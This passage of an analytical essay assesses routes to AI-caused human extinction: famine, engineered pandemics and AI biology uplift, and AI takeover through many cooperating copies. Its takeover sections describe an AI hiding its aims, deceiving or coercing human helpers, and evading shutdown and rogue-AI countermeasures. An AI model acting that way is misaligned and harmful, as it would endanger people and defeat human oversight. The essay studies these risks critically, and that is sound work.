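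That result supports his worry about skills only weakly, because the developers took the quiz a few minutes after the task and it covered a single tool. The experiment doesn't show how many people will still be able to repair a tractor's software in 2036, or how quickly others could learn if their lives depended on it.

Smith fears this scenario less than a biological attack. No AI company has a monopoly, and he expects that to continue. If the AI that wrote the software for harvesters turned against people, they could probably ask a different AI to fix it. He acknowledges that this might not work if all the AI systems worked together against people, or if the hostile system locked people out so that no other AI could help.

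His reasoning holds if the other systems are independent. Two companies' products could share an underlying model, data centres or a security flaw, and a single attack might then disable both the farm machinery and the AI meant to repair it. Farmers could reduce this danger cheaply by keeping old versions of their software offline and using machines with manual controls.

Losing electricity would be worse than losing tractors. Without power, cities have trouble pumping water and fuel, keeping food cold and paying for deliveries. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The scenario gave the AI control of robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. Participants found they first needed to establish who was behind the attack, because the international response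 depended on it. The exercise is useful for studying how officials might react, but it isn't evidence that an AI system could seize water and power supplies, because the scenario assumed it already had.

Smith's estimate of a few weeks also seems too short for the world as a whole. The world usually stores enough grain to cover more than three months of normal use, though China holds about half of it and other countries would struggle to move theirs without working transport. Farms smaller than two hectares grow roughly a third of the world's food, and many of them use little machinery. Losing farm software might barely affect a village with its own fields and grain store, though a city that depended on daily deliveries could run out of food in days.

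The world supported about a billion people in 1800, before tractors, power stations or factory-made fertilizer. Modern societies could not return to that way of farming in time to save everyone, because they lack the draught animals, hand tools and experience, and now have more than eight times as many people to feed. A lasting failure of farm machinery and electricity could therefore kill billions. But it would be easier to survive than a nuclear winter, because it would leave the soil, seeds and climate intact.

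An AI system that shut down the world's power grids would also have to protect an electricity supply for itself and keep people from seizing it or cutting it off.

### From collapse to extinction

Any of these famines would leave far more survivors than humanity needs to persist. In biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest group with a good chance of lasting a long time. Vermeer puts it at a few thousand for humans.

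No exact number of people separates survival from extinction, but larger groups have better odds. A very small group faces inbreeding, and it can die out through bad luck, such as an epidemic or several years with few births. The odds also depend on whether survivors can reach each other. If five thousand people were split into a hundred groups of fifty that never met, each group would face the risks of a very small population and could die out separately.

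Small groups can do better than the general figure suggests. The people of Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic, descend from about fifteen settlers, most of whom arrived in the nineteenth century. Asthma is unusually common among the islanders, who probably inherited it from those few ancestors, but the community has survived. However, it has had help from passing ships, which survivors of a global collapse could not count on.

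A famine tends to become less likely to cause extinction as it kills more people, because the remaining food stores last longer and even very poor harvests may feed those who are left. A person who eats 1,911 calories a day needs about 200 kilograms of grain a year, so one million people could live for ten years on 2 million tonnes, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual grain harvest.

Stored food has to be within reach of the people who need it, and grain can rot, burn or be taken by armed groups who waste it. But a famine would kill everyone only if every community with food lost it and nobody could grow, catch or gather enough to live on.

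People could also change what they eat. In the nuclear winter models, eating crops normally fed to animals saves many lives. The war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot leaves 2.5 billion people without food, but there would be enough for everyone if people wasted nothing, fed no crops to livestock and shared food equally across the world. Researchers have also proposed foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood, and fast-growing seaweed. Nobody has produced these on anything like the scale needed to feed the whole population, and a collapsing society would find it hard to start, but a few thousand or a few million survivors would need far less.

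Survival is only the beginning of recovery. If 5,000 people increased their numbers by 1% a year, they would take about 1,200 years to reach a billion:

5,000 × 1.01^1,227 ≈ 1 billion

During that time, one more disaster could wipe them out. The RAND report, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, warns that a viable population could still face a high risk of extinction because it would be so vulnerable to the next catastrophe. If each century brought a 1% chance of such a disaster, the total risk over twelve centuries would be about 11%. At 10% a century, it would be 72%. These percentages are only illustrations, and the danger should fall as the population grows and spreads out, but they show that people who survived the first few years could still go extinct later.

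Survivors could probably rebuild at least a farming society. They would have domesticated crops and animals, metal tools and books full of useful knowledge. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world without any of these advantages, so developing it probably does not require extraordinary luck.

It is less certain that survivors could rebuild industry. The industrial revolution happened only once, and it relied on easily mined coal. People have since extracted much of the most accessible coal and oil. Survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities and might use wood, water and wind for power, but nobody knows whether that would be enough. If humanity survived for thousands of years but never regained modern technology, it would have escaped extinction but might still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

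A rebuilt civilization could also be worse than the one it replaced. One commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but argues that destroying today's nuclear powers could also damage international cooperation and end good features of liberal democracy that might not arise again. The same war could lead to the release of biological weapons while weakening the defences against them. Recovery might still succeed, but the number of survivors alone is not enough to establish that.

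All of these arguments for survival assume that nobody is trying to stop the survivors. A hostile AI system that was still working could search for hidden grain stores and attack villages that had learned to grow mushrooms, provided that it had power, machines and some way of finding people. It could also use one method to make up for the weaknesses of another. The RAND report suggests that a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the places where survivors had gathered.

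## Engineered pandemics

Someone who released a contagious pathogen would not have to make enough of it to reach everybody, because it would multiply inside the people it infected and they would carry it to others. A large nuclear war takes thousands of warheads and deliberately heating the planet takes a whole industry, but a pandemic could start from one laboratory. This is why people who think AI could physically wipe out humanity most often have an engineered pandemic in mind. Such a pandemic would also leave power stations and data centres intact, which would matter to an AI system that depended on them.

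The RAND team took this route more seriously than nuclear war. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that they judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. They thought someone could probably design several pathogens that together killed nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI system could release them so that they quickly reached the whole world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI system would have to infect them anyway or kill them by other means.

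Biologists dispute whether anyone could design such pathogens. The importance of isolation is easier to establish, because it follows from simple arithmetic.

### Fatality and exposure

Let *N* be the number of people alive, *u* the share of them whom the pathogen never reaches, and *f* the share it kills among those it does reach. Then:

survivors = N × [u + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

The term *u* counts people who never meet the pathogen, and the rest of the bracket counts people who meet it and live. With *N* at 8.2 billion, the formula gives these results:

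| Fatality among the exposed (f) | Share never exposed (u) | Exposed people who survive | People never exposed | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 812 million | 82 million | about 890 million |
| 90% | 0.01% | 820 million | 820,000 | about 820 million |
| 100% | 1% | none | 82 million | 82 million |
| 100% | 0.01% | none | 820,000 | 820,000 |
| 100% | 0.00006% | none | about 4,900 | about 4,900 |

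At 90% fatality, most survivors are people who caught the disease and recovered, so the number who avoided it has little effect on the total. At 100% fatality, the only survivors are people who were isolated from the disease. Only the last row has fewer than 5,000 survivors, the forecasters' threshold for extinction.

People can avoid infection by luck, but a very contagious disease leaves little room for it. In the simplest model of an epidemic, people meet at random and never change their behaviour. Let *R* be the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The share who escape is then the solution to:

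u = e^(−R × (1 − u))

If *R* is 3, roughly the value for the first strain of Covid, about 6% of people escape infection, or 490 million. If *R* is 30, the share is about one in 10 trillion, which is less than one person in the world's population. With a pathogen that contagious, any unexposed survivors would have avoided it in ways the model leaves out, such as living on islands, not travelling, and turning strangers away.

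### The dispute over AI-designed superviruses

The blogger Noah Smith worries more about biological attack than about farm software. In 2023 he argued that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were not yet a threat to humanity because they could only talk. They would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach them how. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he admits he did not foresee that LLMs would soon write software and carry out long tasks by themselves.

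Smith's new scenario is set in a near future where robots do most of the work in virology laboratories and AI designs viruses in simulation. A terrorist who wants everyone dead removes the safeguards from an AI system that is nearly as good as the best available. The terrorist has it design a hundred viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid and fatal to 90% of those infected, with a long delay before symptoms. It then hacks into laboratories around the world, on his instructions, to make and release the viruses. Smith thinks this would quickly end civilization and quite possibly the human species, but he writes that he doesn't know whether anyone could actually do it.

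The large number of viruses would raise *f*. If each virus killed 90% of the people who had survived the earlier ones, two would kill 99% and three would kill 99.9%. But the additional viruses would do much less to lower *u*, because travel would collapse once people began dying, which would slow every virus still spreading, and an island that turned away a ship would keep out every virus its passengers carried.

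Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes a sharp reply to Smith from Claus Wilke, a computational biologist who has designed viruses and proteins. Wilke accepts that somebody may one day use an AI-designed agent to kill up to a couple of thousand people, which would be terrible but would not threaten humanity. He is quite confident that nobody needs to worry about an attack that kills millions, "at least not for another few decades."

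Wilke first points to a trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads. Some influenza viruses infect the upper airways, so they pass easily from person to person but usually cause milder illness. Others infect the lower lungs, where they do more damage but spread less easily. He sees no good reason to think AI could design a virus with the advantages of both.

He also argues that a virus kills the most people when it is only moderately deadly. Covid was mild enough for many people to ignore, so they kept spreading it, and some spread it without feeling ill. He calls it a nearly perfect pandemic virus and doubts that a designed one could do more damage.

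The last claim is hard to reconcile with history. Covid killed well under 1% of humanity, a smaller share than the influenza of 1918 and a far smaller one than the Black Death. Medicine was much worse then, but those diseases show that a pathogen can be far deadlier than Covid and still spread widely.

The trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how easily it spreads is real, but it is a pattern in pathogens that evolved, and evolution selects for spread rather than deadliness. Covid shows how the link can weaken, since people could pass it on before they felt ill. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that people could build worse pathogens than nature has, just as engineers have made materials much stronger than any in nature. The comparison shows that natural pathogens don't set the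 limit, but not that anyone knows how to make worse ones.

Wilke's best argument is that nobody has done the basic science needed to build a virus that is both very deadly and very contagious, and that AI could not work it out without long and expensive experiments. Specialists interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* doubt that even the world's best virologists could make one today. But David Manheim, who founded a research organization on long-term risks, told Transformer that he isn't sure how far away the ability is, and finds that very worrying.

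### How fast biology advances

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) starts from almost the same premise as Wilke but reaches a much darker conclusion. It grants that in 2026 even a scientist at the forefront of the field could not make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but it argues that AI is dangerous because it speeds up biology as a whole. Scientists can't advance a field without also learning the parts that would help an attacker, so that knowledge would arrive even if every AI system refused to help with weapons. If humanity would have learned enough within a hundred years without AI, and AI compresses that century of progress into a decade, an attacker could have the means by 2036.

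The disagreement with Wilke is therefore mostly about speed. If the missing science would take thirty years at today's pace, AI would have to triple that pace for it to arrive by 2036. If it would take a hundred, AI would have to increase the pace tenfold.

AI has already made some steps much faster. Transformer reports that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind tool, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, when working out one used to take months or years in the laboratory. AI can now design whole viruses too. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) describes work by a Stanford-led team as the first use of AI to create an organism never seen in nature. This work falls short of Smith's scenario because, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, the AI-designed viruses that scientists have built infect bacteria, not people.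 The researchers also had to build the viruses and test which ones worked.

Testing is likely to remain the slow part, because producing designs faster doesn't make cells and animals grow faster. An attacker also couldn't find out how well a new pathogen spreads through human society without letting it spread, so a design that looked perfect in simulation might fail in its first hundred patients.

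One commenter objects that the post assumes AI will speed up biology but not the institutions that manage its dangers. The post replies that the balance between attack and defence doesn't matter, because attackers have almost no ability to cause extinction today and sufficiently advanced biology would give them some. This argument shows that the risk would rise, but not by how much. Better vaccines, air filters and early warning could keep a new risk very small, and AI might improve all of them. Another commenter guesses that states have been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades and have never wanted to, but gives no evidence that would outweigh the specialists' doubts.

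Faster research could also lead to more accidents. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that experts hotly debate how large the risk of a catastrophic laboratory accident is. But an accident is unlikely to cause extinction, because a single escaped pathogen would have to be both extremely lethal and extremely widespread by chance, and nobody would be working to infect the communities it missed.

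### Known agents and new ones

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Most studies of biological uplift test whether AI helps beginners do things that trained biologists can already do. Making a known agent takes skill, equipment and patience, but someone has already done it and written down how. There are no instructions for making a pathogen that could cause extinction, so an LLM that explained every published procedure perfectly might still be no use for inventing such a pathogen.

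*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which tested the easier kind of help. The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

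For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day. They received training only in safety and the basics of using an LLM. Their five tasks together resembled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus they tried to make was harmless. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

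Only four of the 77 participants with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the LLM group succeeded in keeping cells alive (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain the gap. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that LLMs made success less likely. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM.

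The LLMs may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40% on the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. On 21 of the 22 smaller steps they tracked, a larger share of the LLM group succeeded, so the LLMs may have helped beginners get further without getting them to the end. A real attacker might also have more than eight weeks.

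But the trial also made the work easier than it would be in real life. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. A group starting from nothing would have to find its own laboratory and materials and complete the whole project without attracting attention.

LLMs helped far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted, although the experts had no LLMs and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. LLMs working alone often did better than beginners using them, so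 the beginners were not using them as effectively as they could have.

These trials suggest that knowledge is becoming a weaker barrier than practical skill. Practical skill matters less if robots do the work, as in Smith's scenario. Transformer reports that some laboratories already let researchers order experiments from AI-controlled robots, but that bioengineering is still too complicated to automate fully.

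Both trials used LLMs from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026, so most of the newer evidence comes from the companies that make them. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping beginners cause severe biological harm. In early 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model yet, but said it did not know how well its test results predicted help in the real world. When Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from their models, they found that the models generally made experts faster but confused beginners with vague answers and poor judgement.

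Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worry more about skilled people than beginners, because a disgruntled virologist with AI help has a much better chance of making a weapon than someone with no training. They also doubt that a lack of knowledge is all that holds attackers back. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, adds that biological weapons are not only difficult to make but also bad weapons, since an attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects.

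*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a critique of Toby Ord's estimates, quotes an interview in which he says that wider access to biotechnology could make the pool of people able to use it thousands or millions of times larger, and so more likely to include someone who wants to cause a worldwide catastrophe. That is a good reason to fear more attacks, but it becomes a reason to fear extinction only once somebody has worked out how to make a pathogen capable of causing it.

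Anthropic assesses its models against separate thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). A model that crossed CB-1 could lead to more attacks, some of which might kill a great many people. CB-2 is more relevant to extinction, but it is still a much lower bar than extinction itself, because a new pathogen could be far worse than Covid and still leave billions of people alive.

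### The people a pathogen would miss

If someone made a pathogen that killed everyone it infected, the number of survivors would depend entirely on *u*. Covid gave some idea of how well large populations can isolate themselves. Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study that counts China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of the pandemic. China has land borders with 14 countries and had the first known outbreak, so a refuge doesn't have to be remote. But Covid spread widely in both places during 2022, after a more contagious variant appeared.

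Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 11,000 people, also had no community spread of COVID-19 until late 2022. Its population alone would keep humanity above the forecasters' extinction threshold. Most people survive COVID-19, and communities would have a much stronger reason to turn visitors away if a disease killed everyone it infected.

A sealed community must feed itself as well as keep the disease out. Researchers at the University of Otago and elsewhere scored island countries on their population, location, resources and society to find the best places to prepare as refuges. Australia came first because it produces far more food and energy than it needs. It was also among the countries that did best in the models of nuclear famine.

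These refuges would work only if people closed them in time. A pathogen with a long delay before symptoms could reach Australia and Tuvalu before anyone knew it existed, making border closures useless. The survivors would then be people who were already cut off, such as winter crews in Antarctica, sailors on long submarine patrols and a few peoples who refuse contact with outsiders. These groups are small and could not easily find one another, and the crews depend on outside supplies. Undetected spread is therefore the most credible way for a pandemic to bring humanity close to extinction. The pathogen would also have to kill almost everyone it infected, and doctors everywhere would have to miss it until it was too late.

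A sealed community could eventually come out if the pathogen lived only in people, because it would die out along with those it infected. If the pathogen also lived in animals, soil or water, the community might have to stay sealed off permanently.

Mirror bacteria might be able to cause human extinction. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating one. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* explains that such bacteria could infect people, animals and crops, and that immune systems would struggle to recognise and kill them. They could feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images.

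If the scientists are right, mirror bacteria might escape two of the usual limits on a pandemic. People would have little natural resistance, and bacteria living in soil and wild animals could reach even a community that admitted no visitors. They might also destroy its crops. But nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the warning is based on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria, and nobody can be sure how well a mirror one would grow outside a laboratory. BlueDot Impact says full mirror organisms are still decades away. The scientists thought they would take at least a decade to make, so they are at or beyond the edge of the near term unless AI greatly speeds up the work.

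To cause extinction with a pathogen that spread mainly between people, an attacker would still have to find the communities the pathogen had missed. A terrorist group could hardly search every inhabited island while the society that supplied its ships and fuel was collapsing. An AI system would face the same problem if it still relied on human workers. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a system already in control could order some people to kill the rest, or have a few people make weapons under a false pretext. A system with that much power could kill the survivors of a pandemic, but it might also be able to cause extinction without one.

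## How AI systems could take control without killing most people first

Conquerors usually kill only enough people to convince the rest that resistance is pointless, and then govern. If AI systems took over this way, remote islands and sealed communities would offer little protection against extinction, because the systems could deal with them later. Counting the survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic makes sense for a different kind of attack, in which an AI system kills people until nobody is left.

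The main reply to RAND from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, is that someone seizing power only has to destroy people's ability to resist, and that killing everyone would be much easier afterwards.

### The Dutch surrender of 1940

The Observatory's example is the German conquest of the Netherlands. On 14 May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people. The country surrendered a few hours later, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's online encyclopedia. The Netherlands had about 9 million inhabitants, so the bombing killed roughly one in 8,000. Including the roughly 2,300 Dutch soldiers who died in the week's fighting, the share was still only about one in 2,600.

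But besides its bombers, Germany sent about 750,000 men against 280,000 Dutch soldiers, and its airborne troops still failed to capture The Hague on the first day. The Dutch commander surrendered because he faced a far larger army, Rotterdam was in ruins, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht too. An AI system that killed 1,150 people and had no army to send afterwards would probably just make people fight harder.

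Germany needed far fewer people to run the Netherlands than to conquer it. Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-education site, puts the occupiers' supervisory administration at about 2,000 officials, or one for every 4,500 inhabitants. That was enough because the Dutch civil service kept working. The queen and her ministers had fled to Britain, and Joods Monument's *Civil administration* explains that the most senior civil servants ran the ministries in their absence. The Germans replaced only a few of them with Nazi sympathizers.

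The analogy fits AI best here, because a system that gained control of the top of a working state would not have to build its own. But the 2,000 officials could call on German police and soldiers when somebody refused an order. An AI system would also need people or machines to enforce its orders.

The Dutch also had a commander who could surrender for nearly the whole country, but nobody can do that for humanity, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. People also tend to surrender because they expect to live. If they believed an AI system meant to kill them all, they would have a strong reason to keep fighting, so the system would have to hide that aim or not yet have it.

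What happened next supports the Observatory's claim that control makes killing easier. It is much harder to hide from a government that holds the population register than from a bomber. Focke's *1940–1942 Occupation, Oppression, Persecution* describes how the occupiers identified and registered the Jews of the Netherlands, separated them from other people, took their possessions and brought them to the Westerbork camp. The Germans murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, and Dutch officials and police helped find them.

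The occupation lasted five years and ended when a stronger coalition defeated Germany. The Observatory thinks a loss of control to AI would probably be permanent, which would give the AI billions of years to carry out its plans. Permanent control is more plausible after a worldwide takeover than after a partial one, which would leave rivals who could fight back.

Taking control first would also change RAND's list of what an AI system needs to cause extinction, which Vermeer sets out in Scientific American. The system would not need to aim for human extinction from the start, and it could gain control of missile launchers or chemical plants after it came to power. It would still have to be able to run without people before it killed the last of them. RAND's estimates of how many people would survive each weapon may be right, but they don't put an upper limit on the risk from a system that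 already governs. The argument for extinction by this route depends on whether AI could take control.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Older arguments that AI could take over usually relied on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than any person. Nick Bostrom imagined a system that could redesign itself, break into software all over the world, manipulate people and invent cheap weapons that overpowered armies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that none of this is necessary, because AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

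He supposes that people "for some weird reason" keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why the systems would want to. Each system can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training the first one is very expensive, but running another copy is cheap.

Let *T* be the number of computing operations needed to train the system, and *r* the number per second needed to run one copy. The computing that trained the system could then run this many copies for a year:

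copies = T / (r × number of seconds in a year)

Karnofsky sets *T* at 10³⁰ and *r* at 10¹⁴. *T*/*r* is then 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, so the developer could run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. He doesn't count the copies' longer hours. If they ran all week instead of for 40 hours, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

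He expects the number of copies to keep growing. They could rent more hardware with money they earned, and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had, until there were billions of them.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- AI reaches human level around 2036, in a single system that can do more or less any intellectual task.
- Training that system takes 10³⁰ operations. This is about ten times what Karnofsky's source, a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, expected to be available by then.
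- Running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate.
- One copy does about as much useful work as one person.

The low running cost has aged worst. Developers have since found that many AI systems give better answers if they compute for longer before answering, which makes each answer more expensive. The forum post *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* works out what this could mean for Karnofsky's number. It supposes that the first AI systems to match top human experts cost ten times as much as the experts, who earn $300 an hour, and that a company has $15 million worth of computing an hour:

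$15,000,000 / $300 / 10 × 4 = 20,000 experts

The 4 reflects the roughly four hours an AI system can work for each hour a person works. Twenty thousand experts would make a formidable research organization, but humans would still vastly outnumber them. But this shortage of AI workers could last three months or less, according to the post. If efficiency improved fiftyfold in a year, the 20,000 would become a million.

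Karnofsky's training figure of 10³⁰ operations also looks high if human-level AI arrives early. It is 10,000 times the threshold for a frontier model in California's law. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the hardware OpenAI used to run its models could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would take about 270 years. If developers reached human level with a hundredth of Karnofsky's training computing, and each copy needed the same computing to run, his formula would give 3 million copies instead of 300 million.

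Epoch AI also estimated how much work existing hardware could do. It assumed that OpenAI's GPT-5 model produced roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a person's working day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

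An older method divides the available computing by the amount a human brain is thought to do, and gives only about 100,000. The estimates vary so widely because nobody has a good way to convert a computer's work into a person's.

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million also covers only tasks that AI could already do. Karnofsky imagined a system that reached human level at everything at once, but AI systems have turned out to be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Making more copies of a system that can't run a factory, for example, doesn't give it that ability.

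Forecasts for more advanced systems remain high. *Counting AGIs* quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human equivalents once AI can do most of what people do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Both forecasts depend on AI improving a great deal first.

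Karnofsky's basic point still holds after these corrections, because the number of capable AI systems could grow much faster than any human population. But the first AI systems able to attempt a takeover might number only in the thousands, which would give people a better chance of stopping them. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that the number of copies is a poor measure of what AI can do, because useful work depends on local information, specialized tools and permission to act.

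### What a takeover would need

A takeover along Karnofsky's lines would need all of the following:

1. Many capable copies are running, or soon could be.
2. Enough of them share a purpose and act on it together.
3. They have access to money, machines and weapons.
4. Some people help them, knowingly or not.
5. They have enough time before people mount an effective response.

A large number of AI copies is the easiest of these conditions to foresee, because companies have a commercial reason to run as many as they can. The others are more doubtful.

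### Whether other AI systems would defend people

Many companies and governments run AI systems, and most of these systems might work against a hostile one. They could search for its copies, repair what it damaged and help people plan their defence. If the hostile system asked another for help, that system might report it.

Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI. But he thinks it fails if AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome would then depend only on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. His conclusion follows, but he gives no reason to believe that AI systems would have such goals and be willing to coordinate. People who expect a balance of power doubt that AI systems would side with one another.

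The premise is most plausible for copies of one model, because they have the same training and a flaw in one copy's goals is likely to be in all of them. Even then, the copies might not cooperate well. Sienicki and Sienicki note that coordination between parallel copies can be unreliable. Models from different companies have less in common, although their developers use similar methods and might introduce the same flaw.

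No single company's AI would have most of the world's computing power to itself. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI hardware is used outside the leading AI companies. Smaller developers probably use some of it, and some runs freely available models or other kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems. But OpenAI and Anthropic could take a much larger share within a few years, and the chips running recommendation systems would help defend against a takeover only if their owners could quickly repurpose them.

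Running fewer AI systems would not necessarily be safer. Karnofsky argues that if people ran only a few human-level systems, any that escaped would find plenty of computing power and little competition for it.

One company's AI would probably have rivals, which is a strong reason to doubt that it could take over the world alone. That reason is much weaker if most advanced systems share a flaw, and nobody knows how similar the goals of future systems will be.

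### Machines, money and human helpers

Sienicki and Sienicki write that cognitive ability does not automatically bring an AI physical, economic or political power. A model that can affect very little in an isolated test could do a great deal if it were connected to company accounts or industrial machinery. Even then, a more intelligent model would still have to wait for concrete to set, and a bank may still require an authorized person to approve a payment.

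Karnofsky replies that people will probably give AI systems this access themselves, because it will be profitable. He expects AI to take part in high-level business decisions and perhaps to operate large numbers of vehicles, robots, military drones and aircraft. In his scenario the systems mostly behave well while their numbers and influence grow. He also argues that we should worry about AI systems even if they don't have bodies, just as we would worry about a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilization using only the Internet.

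People attacking from off Earth would worry us, but they would still need somebody on Earth to handle weapons and build things. They could do enormous damage to computer networks but might still be unable to occupy a city. AI would face the same constraint, so its physical power by 2036 will depend heavily on what people have connected it to, which governments can observe and limit. Karnofsky himself thinks AI systems would need their own property, where they could run servers and factories without people shutting them down.

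Until AI controls enough machines, people would have to do the physical work. Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit them with money, threats, deception or promises of good treatment later. The Existential Risk Observatory says AI could also manipulate people's beliefs so thoroughly that many would not resist. People could help without knowing about a takeover, or without supporting it, just as most of the Dutch officials who kept their posts after Germany invaded in 1940 were not Nazis.

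Recruiting people who do know the plan would be dangerous for the AI. Suppose it had 1,000 such helpers, each with a 1% chance of telling the authorities. If they decided independently, the chance that none of them talked would be:

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

That is about 1 in 23,000. Helpers who didn't know about the plan couldn't betray it, but their work would have to look innocent to them, which would be hard to arrange if it involved weapons.

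### Whether people would have time to respond

AI systems that tried to seize power would probably fail at first, and each failure would warn people to improve their defences. Karnofsky expects some such warnings but doubts they would be enough. He compares the AI systems to the population before a revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless attacks on the government, then rises up quickly when it sees a real chance of winning.

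Many revolts fail, though, often because the rebels misjudged their chances or moved before others were ready to join. AI systems could make the same mistakes. If many systems sought power, at least one would probably act too early and expose the danger while people could still contain it. Whether that helped would depend on how people responded. Companies that made a lot of money from AI might treat the incident as a fault, fix it, and carry on.

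The RAND exercise on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents suggests how hard a late response could be. RAND ran the scenario four times, and many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the rogue AI had already spread through so many computer systems.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three emergency measures that the United States might be able to take quickly, by itself and with worldwide effect. It could explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, try to shut down the Internet, or release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue system. He concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable:

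- Buildings would shield many computers from the nuclear pulse, while the damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.
- The Internet has too many alternative routes to shut down completely, and essential services depend on it.
- Programs that hunt a rogue AI are still speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

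Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. These would work best while the rogue system was still in a few known places, so their success depends heavily on how soon people notice it. He mainly recommends coordinating and planning before a crisis and preventing a rogue AI from spreading worldwide.

Another RAND paper suggests, more optimistically, that engineers could design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* expresses less confidence that this would work but notes how valuable success would be. Defences that could stop a superintelligence acting on its own would also stop one obeying a criminal, a hostile government or a company trying to seize power.

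## Whether AI could survive without people

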